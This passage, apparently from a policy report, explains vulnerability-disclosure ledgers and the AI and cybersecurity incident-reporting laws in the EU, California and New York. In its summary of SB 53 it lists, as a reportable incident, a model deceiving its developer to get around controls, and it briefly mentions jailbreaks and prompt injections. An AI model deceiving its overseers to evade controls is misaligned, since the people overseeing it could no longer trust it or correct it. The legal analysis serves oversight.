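Suppose ExampleCo had published a hash of its record on 12 October 2026, the day after it repaired the file search, and the record itself on 20 December. Customers could confirm that the company hadn't changed the record in between, for example to shorten the exposure window after a customer threatened to sue.

ExampleCo could also put the code in private notices as a shared name for the flaw, which a vendor can't do with a CVE ID if it never intends to publish.

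A match would not prove that the record was true, because ExampleCo could have written a false start date on 12 October and the code would still match. A match also would not prove that the repair worked or that nobody had exploited the flaw.

Anthropic notes that the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Establishing when a code first appeared therefore requires a copy of the ledger saved by someone other than the vendor.

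The ledger also can't show which flaws the vendor left out. If ExampleCo fixed 30 flaws and committed to only 12, the other 18 would not appear in it. ExampleCo could also withdraw an embarrassing entry. Under Anthropic's rules, a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date, but the public never sees the text if Anthropic withdraws the entry before revealing the flaw. This makes sense for mistaken reports about someone else's software, but a vendor could abuse it to hide its own flaws. An independent auditor could address both problems by reading the withdrawn entries and comparing the ledger with the company's closed security tickets.

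Short records can also be guessed. If a record contained only a product name, a type of flaw and a date, an outsider could hash thousands of likely combinations until one matched. ExampleCo could prevent this by adding a long random number to each record and revealing the number with the text.

A ledger would be most useful for a flaw that the vendor can't safely describe yet, such as a jailbreak that still works on other companies' models. For ExampleCo's leak, an ordinary advisory could have told customers in October which dates to check, while a hash would have given them nothing to act on until December.

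### What the laws require

Laws could cover the flaws that vendors leave off voluntary lists. The table shows the main legal duties as of December 2026, including two that have not yet taken effect.

| Law | What triggers a report? | Who receives it? | Does the public see it? | Does a flaw fixed before any known harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Attackers using a flaw in a covered product, or a severe security incident | A national response team and ENISA | Usually not, though the company must inform affected users | No, but anyone may report it voluntarily |
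| Same Act, disclosure from 11 December 2027 | A security update that fixes a flaw in a covered product | The public | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or other serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | A national market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish | Generally no |
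| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised yearly summaries | Generally no, with an exception for some deception by a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by the office | Generally no, with much the same exception |

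None of these duties requires a CVE ID.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act requires a report

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply to users in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's summary, *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an attack using a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix.

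The reporting duty starts only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Flaws found through good-faith testing should not require a report, according to the law's introductory text, which is reproduced with the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). EchoLeak and ShadowLeak therefore probably would not have required a report, since researchers found both and nobody has reported an attack. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days, as ExampleCo does, may never find the evidence that triggers the duty.

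Companies must also report severe incidents, but a missing access check in finished software doesn't fit the law's introductory description of them well. That text describes incidents that affect how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its product, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update. The definition itself is broader and includes events "capable of" harming the security of important data. On its own, it could cover ExampleCo's leak even if nobody had exploited it.

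A company must tell affected users about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and must tell all users where appropriate. If the company is too slow, the national response team can tell users instead. For severe incidents, the team can also inform the public or make the company do so.

A researcher who can't get a CVE ID can voluntarily report any flaw in a covered product to the authorities, even without evidence of an attack. ENISA planned to add this option to its reporting platform after the September launch. The report stays confidential, however, so customers don't receive a notice.

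ENISA's form has optional fields for a CVE ID and a European ID. For an exploited flaw, the final report must give the date a fix or other protective measure became available, but the form has no field for the date the flaw first appeared. Even a regulator could therefore receive a complete report and still not learn how long customers were exposed.

### How far the Act reaches hosted AI

A hosted assistant that people use only in a browser is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, under which software running remotely and "merely accessed by the user" is not covered on that basis alone. Orrick, another law firm, reads the guidance the same way in its summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

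The answer is different when a service comes with an installed app, because the Act also covers remote processing designed by or for the manufacturer if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. The law's example is a mobile app that needs access to a database run by the manufacturer.

The Act doesn't cover the leaking file search if ExampleCo offers its assistant only through a website, but it probably does if ExampleCo also sells a phone app that uses the same file search on the same server. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all have apps, so the Act may cover much of the hosted software behind them. The Commission's guidance is not legally binding, and courts could interpret the Act differently.

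The Act excludes cloud services designed outside the responsibility of a product's manufacturer. If a small company builds an app on a model that OpenAI hosts, the app doesn't bring OpenAI's servers under the Act.

From 11 December 2027, the Act will come much closer to banning silent fixes. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer will have to publicly disclose the flaw it fixes, including a description, the affected product, the impact, the severity and advice for users. This duty will apply whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw and however minor it is, whereas the CVE rules only recommend publishing.

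A manufacturer may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to apply the patch. With a hosted service, that reason for delay no longer applies once the fix has reached every server.

Repairing a server probably counts as making a "security update" available, because the law aims to secure these products "in their entirety", including the remote parts. This is less clear, however, and a provider could argue that it doesn't count, since users have nothing to download. The Commission or a court may have to settle the question.

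Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from this disclosure duty unless the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification. Under the guidance, according to Lewis Silkin, a security update isn't substantial if it adds no new risks and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. A new feature that lets an assistant read email or make purchases might count as substantial. AI companies often add such features, so few of their apps are likely to stay exempt for long.

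### European duties for browser-only services

Two other EU laws apply to services that people use only in a browser. The NIS 2 Directive covers cloud services from medium-sized and large companies, which must report significant incidents to national authorities. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must generally report a personal data breach to a regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high.

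The GDPR reporting duty requires an actual breach, not just a flaw that could have caused one. If ExampleCo's logs showed that a stranger had opened a customer's medical letter, the company would probably have to report it. It has no logs for the first ten days of the leak, so it would have to use other evidence to judge how likely a breach was.

### Incident duties in AI laws

AI laws cover some of the safety failures that CVE excludes, but their reporting duties depend on harm. A jailbreak or false answer that contributed to someone's death could require a report, even though it would never have received a CVE ID. The same failure would not require one if the provider fixed it before anyone was hurt.

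The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the most serious ones. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The reporting duty is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed chapter classifies as high-risk, so it probably has little effect until then.

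A separate duty has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, sets more precise deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
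- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to people's health, their fundamental rights, property or the environment

Under the code, a report should give the incident's start and end dates, which many CVE Records for hosted flaws lack. It should also include any related near misses the developer has noticed, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report. A leak of many people's private files might count as a serious incident if it breached their fundamental rights, but a leak that nobody exploited probably wouldn't.

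California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

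The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The deception category requires no actual harm, so a developer might have to report a problem it had already fixed. The leaks and prompt injections in the documented cases fall far below these thresholds.

Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, and members of the public can also report incidents to the state. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027, and customers probably won't be able to identify a particular product from it.

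In early December 2026, New York's RAISE Act was a few weeks from taking effect. Amendments brought its definition of an incident close to California's, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report one.

None of the reporting duties now in force would clearly have required Microsoft to tell customers about the missing Copilot audit entries. The flaw involved no known attack, and it made customers' records less reliable. The disclosure duty that starts in December 2027 could cover a similar flaw, because Copilot is built into Office programs that customers install. If the duty applied, Microsoft would have to publicly disclose the flaw even if the company again rated it only "important".
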